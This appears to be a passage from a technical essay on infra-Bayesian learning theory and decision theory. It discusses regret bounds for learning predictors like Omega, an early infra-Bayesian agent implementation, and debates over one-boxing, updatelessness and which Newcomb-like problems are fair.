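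The main drawback is the number of policies. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives the best achievable total regret in this setting as order √(Kn) for K arms and n rounds, and Exp3 comes within a logarithmic factor of that. The average regret per episode is then about √(K/n), so the agent needs roughly 100 × K episodes to bring it down to 0.1. The table ignores constants and assumes the agent sees one signal and then chooses between two actions.

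| Possible signals | Policies | Episodes for an average regret of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (transparent Newcomb) | 4 | 400 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 100,000 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 100 million |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 100 billion |

Longer episodes are worse because they allow many more policies. If the agent sees a binary signal before each of three binary choices, it has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 situations to plan for and 2¹⁴ = 16,384 policies. With four choices, it has more than a billion policies. A lower bound of the same order, √(Kn), holds for every algorithm when the arms' losses are noisy and unrelated to one another.

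### Learning Omega's rule instead of testing every policy

An agent with hypotheses about Omega's rule can do much better. Suppose it has a list of J possible rules, one of which is true, and each rule gives a definite outcome for every policy. In each episode the agent picks the remaining rule with the lowest achievable loss and follows the best policy under that rule. If the outcome differs from what the rule implies, the agent crosses the rule off. If the outcome matches, the loss is at most L*, because the true rule is still on the list and its lowest achievable loss is L*. So at most J − 1 episodes can have a loss above L*, however many policies there are. With five candidate rules and 1,024 policies, the limit is four such episodes.

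Kosoy developed an optimistic method of this kind for problems that involve both chance and an adversary. In her setting, the infra-bandit, each arm has a set of outcome distributions, and the agent doesn't know which set belongs to which arm. Each round, the agent chooses an arm and the adversary picks a distribution from that arm's set. In one of her examples, a city sets its traffic lights each day. The expected number of trips on one road is an unknown constant, and so is the expected total on two others, which lead to a beach and a cinema. The split between those two can change arbitrarily from day to day. The agent can learn the constants, but it has to plan for the worst split.

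Her algorithm, imprecise UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), keeps a set of hypotheses that are still plausible. It selects the hypothesis whose best arm has the highest guaranteed reward and plays that arm until the average outcome is informative enough to shrink the set substantially. Then it discards the hypotheses that fit the average poorly and selects again. Selecting a wrong hypothesis does no harm as long as the agent still gets the guaranteed reward, and a lower reward gives the agent evidence against that hypothesis.

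The proof requires each hypothesis to be a set of linear equations on the expected outcome, with coefficients that are linear in the unknown parameters. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret after n rounds is then of order

R × D_Z² × D_W^(5/6) × √n / σ.

D_Z is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, and D_W is the number of independent equations. R is the length of the longest hypothesis vector. The sine σ measures the angle at which the solutions of the equations meet the boundary of the set of possible outcomes, and the bound gets worse as the two get closer to parallel. The number of arms doesn't appear in the bound and can be infinite. If there is also a suitable gap between hypotheses that recommend different arms, regret grows only with the logarithm of n. Hypotheses that state only an inequality, such as "this arm pays at least 0.4 on average", often have poor bounds when the reward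 is the agent's only feedback.

The theorem applies to some predictors when the arms are episode policies, though Kosoy's examples don't include Omega. One such case is the noisy full-box version of transparent Newcomb in which the agent doesn't know the probability ε that Omega fills the box by mistake. For every policy, the probability of each outcome is a linear function of ε, which is all the theorem requires. If the agent initially considers every ε from 0 to 1, it starts with the most optimistic case, ε = 1, in which it can take both boxes and always get $1,001,000. When the box is empty most of the time, the agent rules out high values of ε. Once every remaining value is below 0.999, it switches to one-boxing on a full box. The algorithm doesn't randomise, so it makes no difference whether Omega reads the policy or the agent's program.

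The bound also holds at ε = 0, where the problem isn't pseudocausal. The hypotheses here take the policy as an input, like the acausal hypotheses of the 2020 theory, so the adversary can't choose a false prediction. When episodes repeat and the list of candidate rules is short, the agent finds the best policy without trying every policy, so the impossibility theorem that Kosoy suspects can't apply to that case.

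### A general theory of rates

Appel and Kosoy extended the analysis to any class of models that assign a convex set of outcome distributions to each decision. They point out that a decision can be a policy for a whole episode, with everything that happens in the episode as the outcome. A rule for Omega also fits this format, because it is a model that gives each policy a single distribution.

Their algorithm alternates between estimating the environment and choosing a decision. The estimator works like a prediction market. Each model has a bettor who profits when the model is true and the market's odds disagree with it. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. This limits how much any bettor can win, so the odds can't stay far from a true model for long. Another bettor profits when the market overestimates rewards. This bettor is needed because an estimate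 can be consistent with a true model and still be too optimistic. For example, if a true model implies only that an arm's reward is at least 0.7, and the reward is actually 0.8, an estimate of 0.9 is too high but doesn't contradict the model.

The decision rule depends on the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient, which is roughly the regret that the agent can't avoid on models within a distance ε of its current estimate (ε here is not Omega's error rate). If the coefficient shrinks in proportion to some power of ε, and the estimation errors grow more slowly than n, total regret also grows more slowly than n. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can keep regret below n raised to a fixed power less than 1.

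Getting a concrete rate requires calculating the coefficient for a particular class, and Appel and Kosoy did this for two. For the linear bandits described above, they reduced the factor D_Z² to D_Z, which also improves the bound for an Omega with an unknown error rate. The second class is robust Markov decision processes, where the agent sees the state and the adversary chooses each next state from a set that depends on the state and action. Regret for this class is of order H√(S³An), with H steps per episode, S states and A actions. Neither algorithm is computationally efficient.

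### Opponents who can read the policy

Kosoy cited *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, by Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), when she argued that infra-Bayesian learning was practical in principle. They study a game in which two players' actions jointly determine the next state, and the learner sees the states and its own payoffs but never the opponent's actions. Such an opponent can play the role of the infra-Bayesian adversary. Their algorithm is computationally efficient and has regret of order n^(2/3) relative to the minimax value, which is the most the learner could guarantee if it knew the game.

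They also show why the minimax value is the right target. In their hardest case, the learner must choose the correct action at each of H steps. The opponent scrambles the learner's observations with a new random code in every episode, so the only useful feedback is whether the whole sequence was right. Finding the sequence is then as hard as solving a bandit with 2^H arms. With 20 steps, a learner needs on the order of a million episodes to match the best fixed policy in hindsight.

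Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*, improved the dependence on n to √n. They describe this as the first such worst-case guarantee for these games, although Appel and Kosoy had claimed the same dependence for the minimax target in 2025. The new algorithm may have to track up to (Hn + 1)^S tables of predicted losses. With two steps, five states and 1,000 episodes, that is about 3 × 10¹⁶ tables.

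Liu and colleagues' guarantee doesn't favour one-boxing, even though their opponent, like Omega, sees the learner's policy for the episode before choosing its own. Suppose the opponent decides whether to fill an opaque Box B. The opponent could always leave the box empty, so the minimax value is $1,000, which a two-boxer achieves. Liu and colleagues use a stricter target that counts only the moves the opponent has made. If the box has ever been empty, this target is also $1,000. If it has always been full, the target is $1,001,000, so an agent that has one-boxed in every episode has a regret of $1,000 per episode. In both cases the target treats the opponent's move as independent of the agent's choice and doesn't include Omega's rule for filling the box.

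The table gives the bounds up to logarithmic factors. The papers count states and scale rewards differently, so it is safest to compare the bounds by their dependence on n.

| Method | Hypotheses | Total regret | Guarantee against Omega |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exp3 on K policies | none | √(Kn) | yes, if Omega reads the policy drawn |
| Kosoy | linear infra-bandits | R D_Z² D_W^(5/6) √n / σ | yes, if the rule is linear in its unknowns |
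| Appel and Kosoy | linear infra-bandits | R D_Z √(D_W n) / σ | yes, if the rule is linear in its unknowns |
| Appel and Kosoy | robust Markov decision processes | H √(S³An) | no |
| Tian and colleagues | Markov games | H² (SA)^(1/3) n^(2/3) | no |
| Liu and colleagues | Markov games | H^(3/2) S √(An) | no |

None of these results gives a rate for supra-POMDPs in general, where a hidden state can persist and the agent may never be able to start over. Kosoy wrote in her defence of the theory that nobody had yet proposed an algorithm with a good bound for such hypotheses, though she thought it very likely that one exists. The later papers by Kosoy, by Appel and Kosoy, and by Liu and colleagues do not provide one. Even ordinary POMDPs present this difficulty, because finding the best policy for a known one is already computationally intractable in general.

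### The first implementation

Aryal and colleagues built what they call the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. Their program stores its beliefs as a finite list of a-measures. At every step it computes the worst-case value of each policy on a grid of candidates, including randomised ones, and picks the policy with the highest. It then draws an action from that policy and passes both to the environment, so a simulated predictor can read the policy's probabilities directly.

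The experiment on Newcomb's problem varied the predictor's accuracy from 0.5 to 1 and averaged the results over 1,000 episodes. The agent switched from two-boxing to one-boxing at an accuracy of 0.55, so its average reward fell from 6 with a predictor that guessed at random to 5.5 at the threshold, then rose to 10 with a perfect predictor. The agent also found the best policies in Death in Damascus and the coordination game, some of which are mixed. But it knew the rules of Newcomb's problem from the start and updated nothing as it played, so the experiment is no evidence that it could learn them.

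The agent did have to learn in a separate experiment, the trap bandit, which has no predictor. One of two levers pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the better lever also has a small chance of paying −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent puts ordinary probabilities on which lever is better but none on whether the world is risky. The two kinds of Bayesian agent need a prior for both. One always pulls the lever with the higher expected reward, and the other uses Thompson sampling, which draws a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acts as if it were true.

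| Chance that a world is risky | Agent | Agent's prior for risky | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | infra-Bayesian | none | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 0.99 | Bayesian, greedy | 0.99 | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 0.99 | Bayesian, greedy | 0.01 | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 0.99 | Bayesian, Thompson | 0.99 | 0.075 | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 0.99 | Bayesian, Thompson | 0.01 | 0.645 | 595.2 | 950.4 |
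| 0.01 | infra-Bayesian | none | 0 | 39.6 | 40 |
| 0.01 | Bayesian, greedy | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 0.01 | Bayesian, Thompson | 0.01 | 0.015 | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The figures fit runs of 100 rounds in which the trapped lever has a 1% chance of catastrophe, so each pull of it loses 9.6 on average. A greedy Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior pulls that lever in about 64 of the 100 rounds, while the infra-Bayesian agent typically pulls it once. In safe worlds, however, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret of 39.6 corresponds to pulling the worse lever in 99 of the 100 rounds. It learns which lever has the higher payoff but avoids it because that lever might be trapped. A Bayesian agent with an accurate prior does just as well in risky worlds and far better in safe ones, so the infra-Bayesian agent's advantage is protection against a wrong prior.

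Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their agent's regret grows linearly, so the average regret per round doesn't approach zero. They measure regret against the best policy for the actual world, whereas infra-Bayesian regret compares worst cases. The linear growth is therefore compatible with the theory, but an agent whose world turns out to be safe keeps getting a lower payoff than it could. The program also handles only problems without states, in which the agent sees nothing before it acts. It can't yet run counterfactual mugging or either transparent problem, where the infra-Bayesian treatment of predictors is most distinctive.

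### When no hypothesis fits the environment

All the regret bounds assume that the real environment fits at least one hypothesis. Appel and Kosoy note that if it fits several, a low-regret agent gets at least roughly the highest payoff that any of them guarantees. One critic examined what the theory guarantees in less favourable environments and found the general guarantees weak, though better than those of classical learning theory.

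The critic's most favourable example shows how a partial description can help. As in the earlier example with alternating observations, each observation of 1 adds a loss of 10, and playing action Y instead of X adds a loss of 1. The environment shows a 1 at every square-free position (one not divisible by 4, 9, 16 or any other square above 1) and a 0 elsewhere. A Bayesian agent whose hypotheses all have finitely many states can't represent this sequence. It can have low regret on all its hypotheses and still play Y for as long as the sequence continues.

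An infra-Bayesian agent can hold the hypothesis that every fourth and every ninth observation is 0, with the rest unrestricted. The adversary could then show a 1 in two thirds of positions, for an average loss of 6.67. If the agent played Y on the square-free sequence, the adversary could cause a larger loss by showing that sequence. Only 60.8% of positions would be 1s, but the agent would also lose 1 per round by playing Y, for an average loss of 7.08. This would raise the agent's worst-case loss by 0.41 per round, so an agent with low regret on this hypothesis cannot play Y on that sequence.

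The protection disappears when things go much better than the hypotheses require. Suppose an agent has learned that a hot stove burns its hand, and then several good things happen that none of its hypotheses explains. An adversary that could have prevented them would have had no reason to allow them just to trick the agent into a burn. Touching the stove at that point therefore carries no penalty under any hypothesis, and the agent can do it and still have low regret.

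A hypothesis that caps the average loss from everything other than the stove might solve this, but the critic could find no suitable period for the average. A cap on the average over every 100 rounds fails if good and bad spells keep getting longer. A cap over the agent's whole life would have to depend on the discount factor γ, but learnability requires hypotheses that stay the same as γ approaches 1. If hypotheses could change with γ, the agent might have to consider a stove that burns it for half its life and then turns things to gold.

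A policy that is optimal under a prior can also go wrong. Suppose an agent receives observations that form a Morse code message, which promises 1,000 good observations if the agent plays Y until round 1,000. The promise is false, and a new one follows with a deadline ten times as far away. If the prior gives enough weight to honest messages and very little to other explanations of the code, a Bayesian agent keeps complying for about 18% of its effective lifetime. The critic thought an infra-Bayesian agent could be misled in the same way, and that a prior favouring simple hypotheses might protect both agents.

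A defender of the theory conceded that a regret bound alone doesn't keep the agent away from the stove, but replied that natural algorithms would avoid it. An algorithm like UCB follows a policy that is best under some plausible hypothesis, so it touches the stove only if doing so might help under such a hypothesis. If the prior is rich enough, there may always be a hypothesis like this, and then an occasional touch is ordinary exploration. The critic still found it odd that a change in the weather could remove a guarantee about the stove.

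The defender also looked for a stricter standard than low regret. One candidate seemed to work only if the agent could randomise in a way that the adversary can't observe. Allowing such hidden randomisation would remove most or all of the theory's ability to represent Newcomb-like problems, because Omega's predictions are the adversary's choices and have to match what the agent does.

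## What the limits imply for one-boxing and updateless choice

In the full-box version of transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor, an agent that one-boxes on a full box wins $1 million every time, but an agent can have low regret on the infra-Bayesian encoding without following that policy. Either the theory is too weak, or it is unreasonable to expect a learner to win this game. Kosoy leans towards the second view, though she calls the question debatable.

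### Acting on a hypothesis after an impossible observation

Kosoy's argument has three steps.

1. If a learner sees something that one of its hypotheses says can never happen, it has to drop that hypothesis and act on the others.
2. A fully updateless agent has to keep following the policy that was best under the hypothesis, even after such an observation.
3. An agent can't do both. Since learning is indispensable, a fair decision problem shouldn't require full updatelessness, and pseudocausality should be one of the conditions for fairness.

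Suppose an agent gives weight w to a perfect Omega that follows the full-box rule, and weight 1 − w to a fair coin that decides whether to fill Box B. The agent expects to take both boxes if it sees that Box B is full. Omega would never show such an agent a full Box B, so if the agent does see one, it concludes that the coin filled it and takes both boxes.

An updateless agent chooses its policy before it sees whether the box is full, and it sticks to that policy afterward. Compared with two-boxing, one-boxing on a full box gains $999,000 if Omega's rule holds and costs $500 on average if the coin decides. If the agent gives weight w to Omega's rule and 1 − w to the coin, one-boxing is the better policy when 999,000w > 500(1 − w), so w only has to exceed 1/1,999, or about 0.05%.

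The argument fits this problem imperfectly, because a full box is impossible only for an agent that would two-box on seeing it. If the agent would one-box, Omega's rule makes a full box certain, and the agent can one-box without acting on a refuted hypothesis. The argument fits the empty-box version better. The best policy there is to one-box on seeing an empty box, and an agent with that policy never sees one. A learner that saw one anyway should conclude that Omega's rule is false and take the $1,000 in Box A. But the empty-box version passes Gelb's condition, so the argument supports the stricter 2020 condition, which excludes both versions, better than it supports Gelb's.

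Repetition also keeps the loss from the conflict small in these two cases. Suppose the agent follows the best policy for Omega's rule, but the coin actually determines whether the box is full. Under the full-box rule, the agent gives up $1,000 at each full box until the first empty box refutes the rule, for an average total loss of $1,000 if the coin is fair. Under the empty-box rule, it gives up $1,000 at the first empty box, and that episode refutes the rule. Either way, the agent soon drops the hypothesis and can learn from then on.

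Kosoy's argument would be stronger with a proof of the impossibility theorem she suspects is true. Without it, a reader who expected good learners to solve such problems can point to the policy-level bandit, which solves them when they repeat.

### Which decision problems are fair

For any way of making decisions, one can invent a problem that punishes it, so a poor result counts against an agent only if the problem is fair. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed timeless decision theory, a forerunner of functional decision theory, illustrated this with an agent that always picks the alphabetically first option. Suppose Box A contains $1 million if and only if a predictor predicts that the agent will choose its box alphabetically. This agent does better here than agents that work out the consequences of their choices. Yudkowsky didn't think this made choosing alphabetically rational, since the predictor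 rewards a method of reasoning regardless of what the agent chooses.

He proposed that in a fair problem the outcome may depend on what the agent decides but not on how it reaches the decision. He also required that the agent be certain to face each of these decisions at some point. Read strictly, this requirement excludes counterfactual mugging, where the agent faces a decision only if the coin lands heads. It also excludes the transparent problems, where Omega may ask what the agent would do with a box the agent never sees.

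| Fairness condition | What the outcome may depend on | Which of the six standard problems qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Suited to causal decision theory | actions the agent has already taken | none |
| Yudkowsky's original condition | decisions the agent is certain to face | Newcomb's problem with an opaque box |
| Gelb's pseudocausality | the whole policy, if the agent has some chance of exposing a harmful false prediction | all except the perfect full-box version |
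| Suited to updateless decision theory | the whole policy | all six |

Kosoy regards pseudocausality as looser than the condition that suits causal decision theory and slightly stricter than the one that suits functional decision theory. She did not rule out a condition in between.

The comparison with the alphabetizer doesn't by itself justify excluding the perfect full-box version. In that version, any agent that would one-box on a full box gets the million, however it reasons. The case for exclusion therefore depends on a learnability theorem that nobody has proved.

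Defenders of functional decision theory would keep the problem. As the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz summarises their reasoning in *On Functional Decision Theory*, they judge a pattern of behaviour by how well it serves the agent, and they call one-boxing rational because agents that one-box with transparent boxes end up richer. Schwarz disagrees and argues that an agent looking at two transparent boxes should take both, because it is certain to get $1,000 more that way than by taking one.

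### Reflective consistency against Bayesian updating

An agent is reflectively consistent if it never wishes it had a different way of making decisions. Abram Demski's *Understanding Trust* treats this as a condition of rationality, because a decision theory that recommends switching to another one is in some sense inconsistent. A causal decision theorist fails this condition in Newcomb's problem, since it would want to become a one-boxer before Omega makes its prediction.

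The researcher Scott Garrabrant holds that reflective consistency is important enough to justify giving up Bayesian updating. In a discussion titled *Why the focus on expected utility maximisers*, he argued that reflectively stable agents are updateless. After an observation, they still care about the possible worlds in which they would have observed something else. For example, an agent that pays in counterfactual mugging after the coin lands heads still counts the $10,000 it would have received on tails.

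Garrabrant also accepts a weaker case for maximizing expected utility. Standard arguments for it use the independence axiom, which says that an agent that prefers A to B should also prefer a gamble between A and C to the same gamble between B and C. He thinks the argument for this axiom assumes that an agent stops caring about outcomes once an observation has ruled them out. Without that assumption, an agent may strictly prefer a coin toss between two outcomes to either of them for certain. Another participant replied that updateless decision theory still uses utility functions. Garrabrant answered that the theory could use other preferences over gambles just as easily.

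Kosoy agrees that there is a tension and that agents should depart from Bayesian updating to some extent, as the infra-Bayesian update does. But she thinks an agent can be too updateless. She values learnability more than reflective consistency, so she would give up reflective consistency in problems that aren't pseudocausal.

Her agent wouldn't necessarily notice the sacrifice. An agent that has only the encoded version of the perfect full-box problem expects an empty box under every policy, so it has no reason to prefer a different policy. The agent is reflectively inconsistent if it can represent Omega's actual rule, sees in advance that one-boxing on a full box would win the million, and then abandons that plan when it sees the full box.

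### Whether the theory studies only the statistics of an environment

A commenter on one of Kosoy's podcast interviews drew a different lesson from the failure, arguing that because the theory covers only pseudocausal environments, it deals with their statistics and ignores how they work inside. On this view, progress on transparent Newcomb would probably require some account of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what the agent already knows, such as the output of a program it hasn't run.

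Kosoy replied that infra-Bayesian hypotheses reflect the structure of these problems. An agent that uses this structure should need an amount of data that depends on the problem's complexity, while an agent that tries policies blindly would need far more. The commenter accepted this but still thought the theory was about which actions look good across a probability distribution, and that it would be better to study which facts about the agent's program make it succeed. Kosoy saw some truth in that, because beliefs have to take a form an agent can learn and can't be "a god-given system of logical relationships".

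Her reply holds up well on the amount of data, as the comparison between learning Omega's rule and testing every policy showed. But the commenter's point holds for other kinds of evidence. If an agent could read Omega's program, it could find out what Omega does about a full box without ever being shown one. It can't learn this from a record of past episodes until it changes its policy.

### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

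Kosoy first cited another of her theories in support of her view, but withdrew the claim because she had misdescribed the theory. That theory, presented in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021), deals with an agent that is part of the universe it reasons about. The usual models keep the agent separate from its environment, and their hypotheses predict what the agent will observe. A physicalist hypothesis instead describes the universe from outside, together with the output of every program. The agent knows its own source code and looks for places where the universe runs it.

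To decide whether the universe runs a program, the agent imagines each output the program could give and checks whether the physical world would differ. Kosoy told Filan that if the imagined worlds look the same, the agent can't conclude that the program is running, and if they have nothing in common, the program is certainly running. Partial overlap gives a probability. By this test, the agent expects to see a red room if the physical world depends on what its program would do after the input "red room".

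The calculation needs sets of distributions because the agent has to leave the program's output open. Kosoy explained in the comments on the post that with a single probability distribution, nearly every program would count as running all the time. The agent also has to leave its own future behaviour open, or it couldn't compare the consequences of different actions.

Kosoy says that a physicalist agent one-boxes in a straightforward version of the repeated full-box problem, even with a perfect predictor. She didn't give the calculation, but the definition suggests the reason. Omega fills Box B if and only if the agent's program returns "one-box" on the input "full box". The box's contents therefore depend on that output, so the universe runs the program on that input even if the agent never sees a full box, and the agent has a reason to choose the output carefully.

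This still falls short of full updatelessness, and Kosoy gave two examples.

**Two buttons.** The agent presses button A or button B and then plays Newcomb's problem. Omega fills Box B if and only if the agent would one-box both after pressing A and after pressing B. The agent can't randomise. An updateless agent plans to one-box in both cases and gets $1 million. But a physicalist agent that intends to press A doesn't regard the imagined agent that pressed B as itself, so it treats that agent's choice as unpredictable.

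| After pressing A, the agent | Imagined agent one-boxes after B | Imagined agent two-boxes after B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| two-boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

If the hypothesis places no limit on what the imagined agent does, the worst case favours two-boxing. Kosoy says only that the agent "might" two-box, because the result depends on its other beliefs.

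Suppose an agent sees a green or red light, presses A or B, and then plays Newcomb's problem. The light is always red, but Omega fills Box B if the agent would one-box after green and A, or after green and B. An updateless agent plans to one-box after green and loses nothing by doing so, because the light is never green. Box B is therefore full, and when the agent sees red it takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. A physicalist agent might two-box after either colour, because if it remembered seeing green, it would conclude that its assumptions about the world were wrong. Box B would then be empty, and the agent would get $1,000. Kosoy's original argument about impossible observations still applies here.

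Physicalism isn't yet a satisfactory replacement for pseudocausality. Kosoy noted that it still lacked a learning theory, so no theorem like Gelb's supports its one-boxing. It also requires that an agent's loss never increase merely because the universe runs more computations. This makes death the worst possible outcome for a selfish agent, and it means that an extra world can never make things worse overall. People can easily imagine fates worse than death, and Kosoy calls this mismatch with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory. The surmeasures of the 2020 theory avoid that requirement, but she concedes that they may be contrived.

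### From repeated games to a single game

Yudkowsky and others who favour one-boxing want an agent to do it in a single game, without practice. Asked why she concentrates on repeated games, Kosoy again objected that decision theories take the agent's model of the world for granted, and added that they disagree about what kind of model it is. Evidential decision theory uses a probability distribution, causal decision theory a network of physical causes, and functional decision theory a network that includes logical dependence. Whether an agent could learn such a model from evidence is a separate question, and repeating the game is the simplest way to give the agent evidence.

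Learning makes causal and evidential decision theory harder to tell apart. If Omega foresees each action in the repeated opaque game, a learner that infers causes from correlations will treat its choice as the cause of the box's contents, so it will one-box even if it reasons like a causal decision theorist. Kosoy suggested that one might classify ordinary reinforcement learning as evidential decision theory, but then it is unclear what kind of learner would count as causal.

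For the same reason, the learner's success doesn't refute two-boxing in the single game. The record would look identical if a machine watched the choice and then filled the box, and everyone agrees that one should one-box against that machine. In the single game, the contents were settled before the choice, a fact the record doesn't contain. A causal decision theorist who learned this would switch to two-boxing.

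Repetition can also give one-boxing ordinary causal benefits. Suppose Omega forecasts that the agent will do whatever it did in the previous round. One-boxing then costs $1,000 now and puts $1 million in the box next time. If the agent discounts the next round by a factor γ, one-boxing is worthwhile whenever γ × $1,000,000 > $1,000, or γ > 0.001. A causal decision theorist would one-box in every round except a known last one, because reputation gives no reason to one-box when there is no next round.

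In Gelb's repeated problems, by contrast, Omega predicts each episode's policy correctly without needing a record of past choices. One-boxing today improves tomorrow's forecast only if it changes what the agent will do tomorrow. Her theorem therefore doesn't depend on reputation, but it still concerns an agent with many episodes in which to learn.

Kosoy hopes to extend the results to single games using an idea from Demski. An agent that thinks before it acts can run many thought experiments about a game it will play only once, so deliberation can replace repeated play. In Kosoy's version, part of the agent learns from these experiments, and the computing power available for them plays the role of time. One difficult case is a single meeting with an agent whose source code is visible. The learner would have to discover what source code means by dealing with many different agents, then apply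 that knowledge to a new one. Kosoy said she had only vague ideas about how to do this.

### Whether richer agents are more rational

One-boxers often ask two-boxers why they aren't rich if they are so smart. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), the philosopher David Lewis replied that two-boxers never had a choice about the million, because Omega had reserved it for people it expected to choose irrationally. Their opaque box was already empty when they chose, and taking it alone would have cost them $1,000.

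Lewis asked whether a predictor could do the same to evidential decision theorists. Suppose it announces that it will leave $1 million only for people it expects to make the choice that evidential decision theory calls irrational. With money as the measure of value, that theory favours one-boxing when

P(million | one-box) > P(million | two-box) + 0.001.

If one-boxing is the irrational choice, the predictor rewards it, so P(million | one-box) is near 1 and P(million | two-box) is near 0. But then one-boxing is rational under the theory. If two-boxing is the irrational choice, the same reasoning makes it rational. If the choices tie, the predictor never leaves the million, so both probabilities are near 0 and two-boxing is better by the $1,000 in the other box. Each case contradicts its own assumption, so the announcement can't be true.

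A predictor can therefore make an evidential decision theorist poor for choosing rationally only if the theorist doesn't expect it, whereas a causal decision theorist can foresee being made poor this way. Lewis concluded that the dispute was a standoff, because both sides can consistently maintain their views on whether two-boxers' poverty shows that two-boxing is irrational.

Wells argues in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* that wealth shows who chose well only if everyone had the same opportunities. In the paper's comparison game, the observer fills the opaque box for people with blue eyes. If blue-eyed people happen to one-box and green-eyed people two-box, the one-boxers get rich only because of their eyes, and they would have had $1,000 more if they had taken both boxes. Wells argues that Newcomb's problem is similar, because if Omega relies on a brain scan, one-boxers get rich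 because they have the brain feature that Omega rewards.

Wells then constructs a game that meets this standard. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill, and the player can take the box free or buy it for $3,000. A light gives information about the contents and a forecast of whether the player will buy, and the player can pay $2,000 not to see it. If the predictor is perfect, an evidential decision theorist who sees the light on expects $3,000 from buying and about $2,667 from taking the box free. With the light off, they expect about −$3,667 from buying and −$4,000 from taking it free. They would therefore buy whether the light was on or off, losing $2,000 on average, so they prefer to pay not to see the light and then take the box free, losing $1,000 on average. A causal decision theorist looks at the light, takes the box free and gains $1,000 on average.

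This result counts against evidential decision theory but not against updateless choice. The forecast never affects the contents, so the best policy, which an updateless agent follows, is to look and take the box free. The disagreement is sharper in another of Wells's games, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the player can look inside the opaque box before choosing. Wells says everyone agrees that a player who sees an empty box should also take the $1,000. In the empty-box version of transparent Newcomb, however, the best policy is to leave the $1,000, and an infra-Bayesian agent with that hypothesis plans to do so.

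A learner differs from Wells's players, who believe that each game is their only one and forget it afterwards. When a learner switches from two-boxing to one-boxing, it finds full boxes where it used to find empty ones, so its opportunities depend on a policy it can change. A causal decision theorist can agree that it is rational to adopt a one-boxing policy before Omega's forecast and still deny that one-boxing is rational once the box is full.

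The definition of regret doesn't settle this dispute either, because it already counts Omega's response to the policy. A causal decision theorist could prefer a measure that holds the contents of each box fixed, like the one Liu and colleagues use. Under that measure, one-boxing would always add to the agent's regret.
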